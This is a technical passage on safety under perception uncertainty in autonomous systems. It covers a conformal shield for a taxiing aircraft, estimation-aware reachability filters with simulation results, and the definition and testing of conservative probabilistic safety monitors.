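Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. They divided its position and heading into 15 states and gave it three actions: left, right and straight on. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made the sets larger, so the aircraft left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. Compared with a system that trusted a single estimate, the shielded aircraft completed more runs at 95% coverage but fewer at higher coverage. Getting stuck does little harm on an empty taxiway, but a car stuck on a motorway creates a new danger.

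The shield has the same calibration problem as other conformal methods. Scarbro and colleagues collected data without the shield, but the shield then led the aircraft into a different mix of states. They suggest collecting new data with the shield active and repeating the process, but leave this to future work.

They prove a bound on the risk over many steps only for perfect perception. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

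1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the limit is 96%, so the bound gives almost no protection over a long run.

### Planning for how the error will change

A set around the present estimate does not show how accurate the estimate will be in two seconds. A car may be approaching a place where its sensors work less well, and by the time its uncertainty grows, it may be too late to brake. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes this future uncertainty in the plan.

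Ordinary reachability analysis calculates the states from which even the best control might not prevent a collision. A safety filter takes over from the normal controller just before the vehicle enters one of these states. If the filter relies on an estimated position, the vehicle may already be in one of them before the filter takes over. A fixed margin can help, but it may be too small when the estimate gets worse and needlessly large when the estimate is good.

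Paudel and Borquez make three changes:

1. They add the estimate and its uncertainty to the state, so the calculation includes how the uncertainty will grow or shrink along each path.
2. They treat each new innovation, the difference between a measurement and its prediction, as the move of an opponent. The opponent can choose any value up to κ standard deviations to push the estimate in the most harmful direction.
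3. They enlarge the collision zone by κ times the largest standard deviation of the position.

The designer chooses κ. In two dimensions, κ = 3 gives a probability of at least 98.9% that the true position is outside the collision zone at any given moment, and κ = 2 gives 86.5%.

One of their simulations used a car that drives at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. It measures its position from a beacon, and the measurements get noisier as it drives away. The table shows the results of 2,000 runs for each filter, with κ = 3.

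| Safety filter | Runs with a collision | Share of time steps in which the filter acted | Average closest distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | – | 0.00 m |
| Ordinary, using the estimated position | 61.3% | 19% | 0.04 m |
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 0.15% | 29% | 0.53 m |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 49% | 1.14 m |
| Estimation-aware | 0% | 29% | 0.70 m |

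The new filter was as safe as the largest fixed margin and interfered much less. It prevented only three more collisions in 2,000 runs than the smaller fixed margin did, so a well-chosen fixed margin would have been almost as good here.

The advantage was clearer in a simulation where a pursuer tried to hit the vehicle. Collision rates were 4.1% to 10.7% with fixed margins, depending on the margin and the initial uncertainty, and 0.1% to 2.5% with the new filter. But the new filter intervened in at least 91% of the runs. The region it avoided was on average 14 to 37 times larger than it would have been with perfect knowledge of the position, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the sensor noise large.

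The guarantee applies to each moment separately, so it has the same weakness as 95% coverage per frame. Paudel and Borquez list a guarantee for the whole path as a next step. They also assume that the estimator's errors follow a bell curve and that its stated uncertainty is correct. A Kalman filter with a wrong motion model breaks this assumption, and the safety filter would then allow for smaller errors than the estimator actually makes.

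### When a safety monitor is conservative

Some monitors output the probability that the system will stay safe for the next few seconds. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, define such a monitor as conservative if it never overestimates this probability:

P(system stays safe | monitor's output is p) ≥ p, for every p

Suppose a monitor outputs a 90% chance of safety on 1,000 occasions. It is conservative if the system is expected to stay safe on at least 900 of them, and well calibrated if the expected number is exactly 900. A monitor that always outputs zero is also conservative, but useless, so designers need to check accuracy as well.

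Cleaveland and colleagues' own monitor uses a precomputed table that lists, for each state, the lowest probability of staying safe. While the system runs, an estimator gives the probability of each state, and the monitor averages the table's values, weighted by these probabilities. They prove that the result is conservative if the table is conservative, the estimator is well calibrated, and the monitor's output adds no information about safety once the true state is known.

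A test of the monitor used two simulated water tanks whose sensors sometimes wrongly read completely empty or full. The estimator combined each reading with its earlier estimate, so one false reading did not determine the new estimate. In 74 of 500 runs, a tank ran dry or overflowed. The monitor's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.25 percentage points. When the monitor used only the best estimate of the water level, the average difference was 1.6 points.

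Averaging over the possible states can give a very different estimate of safety from assuming the worst one. Suppose there is a 95% probability that the car ahead is 30 m away and a 5% probability that it is 12 m away. The ego vehicle's chance of staying safe is 99.9% at 30 m and 60% at 12 m. The average is 97.9%, compared with 60% for the worst state.

The average is conservative only if the 5% probability for the shorter distance is right. If fog has raised the real probability to 20%, the true chance of staying safe is 91.9%, and the monitor overestimates it. The worst-state figure of 60% is still an underestimate, but a planner that relied on it would slow down for almost every doubtful reading.
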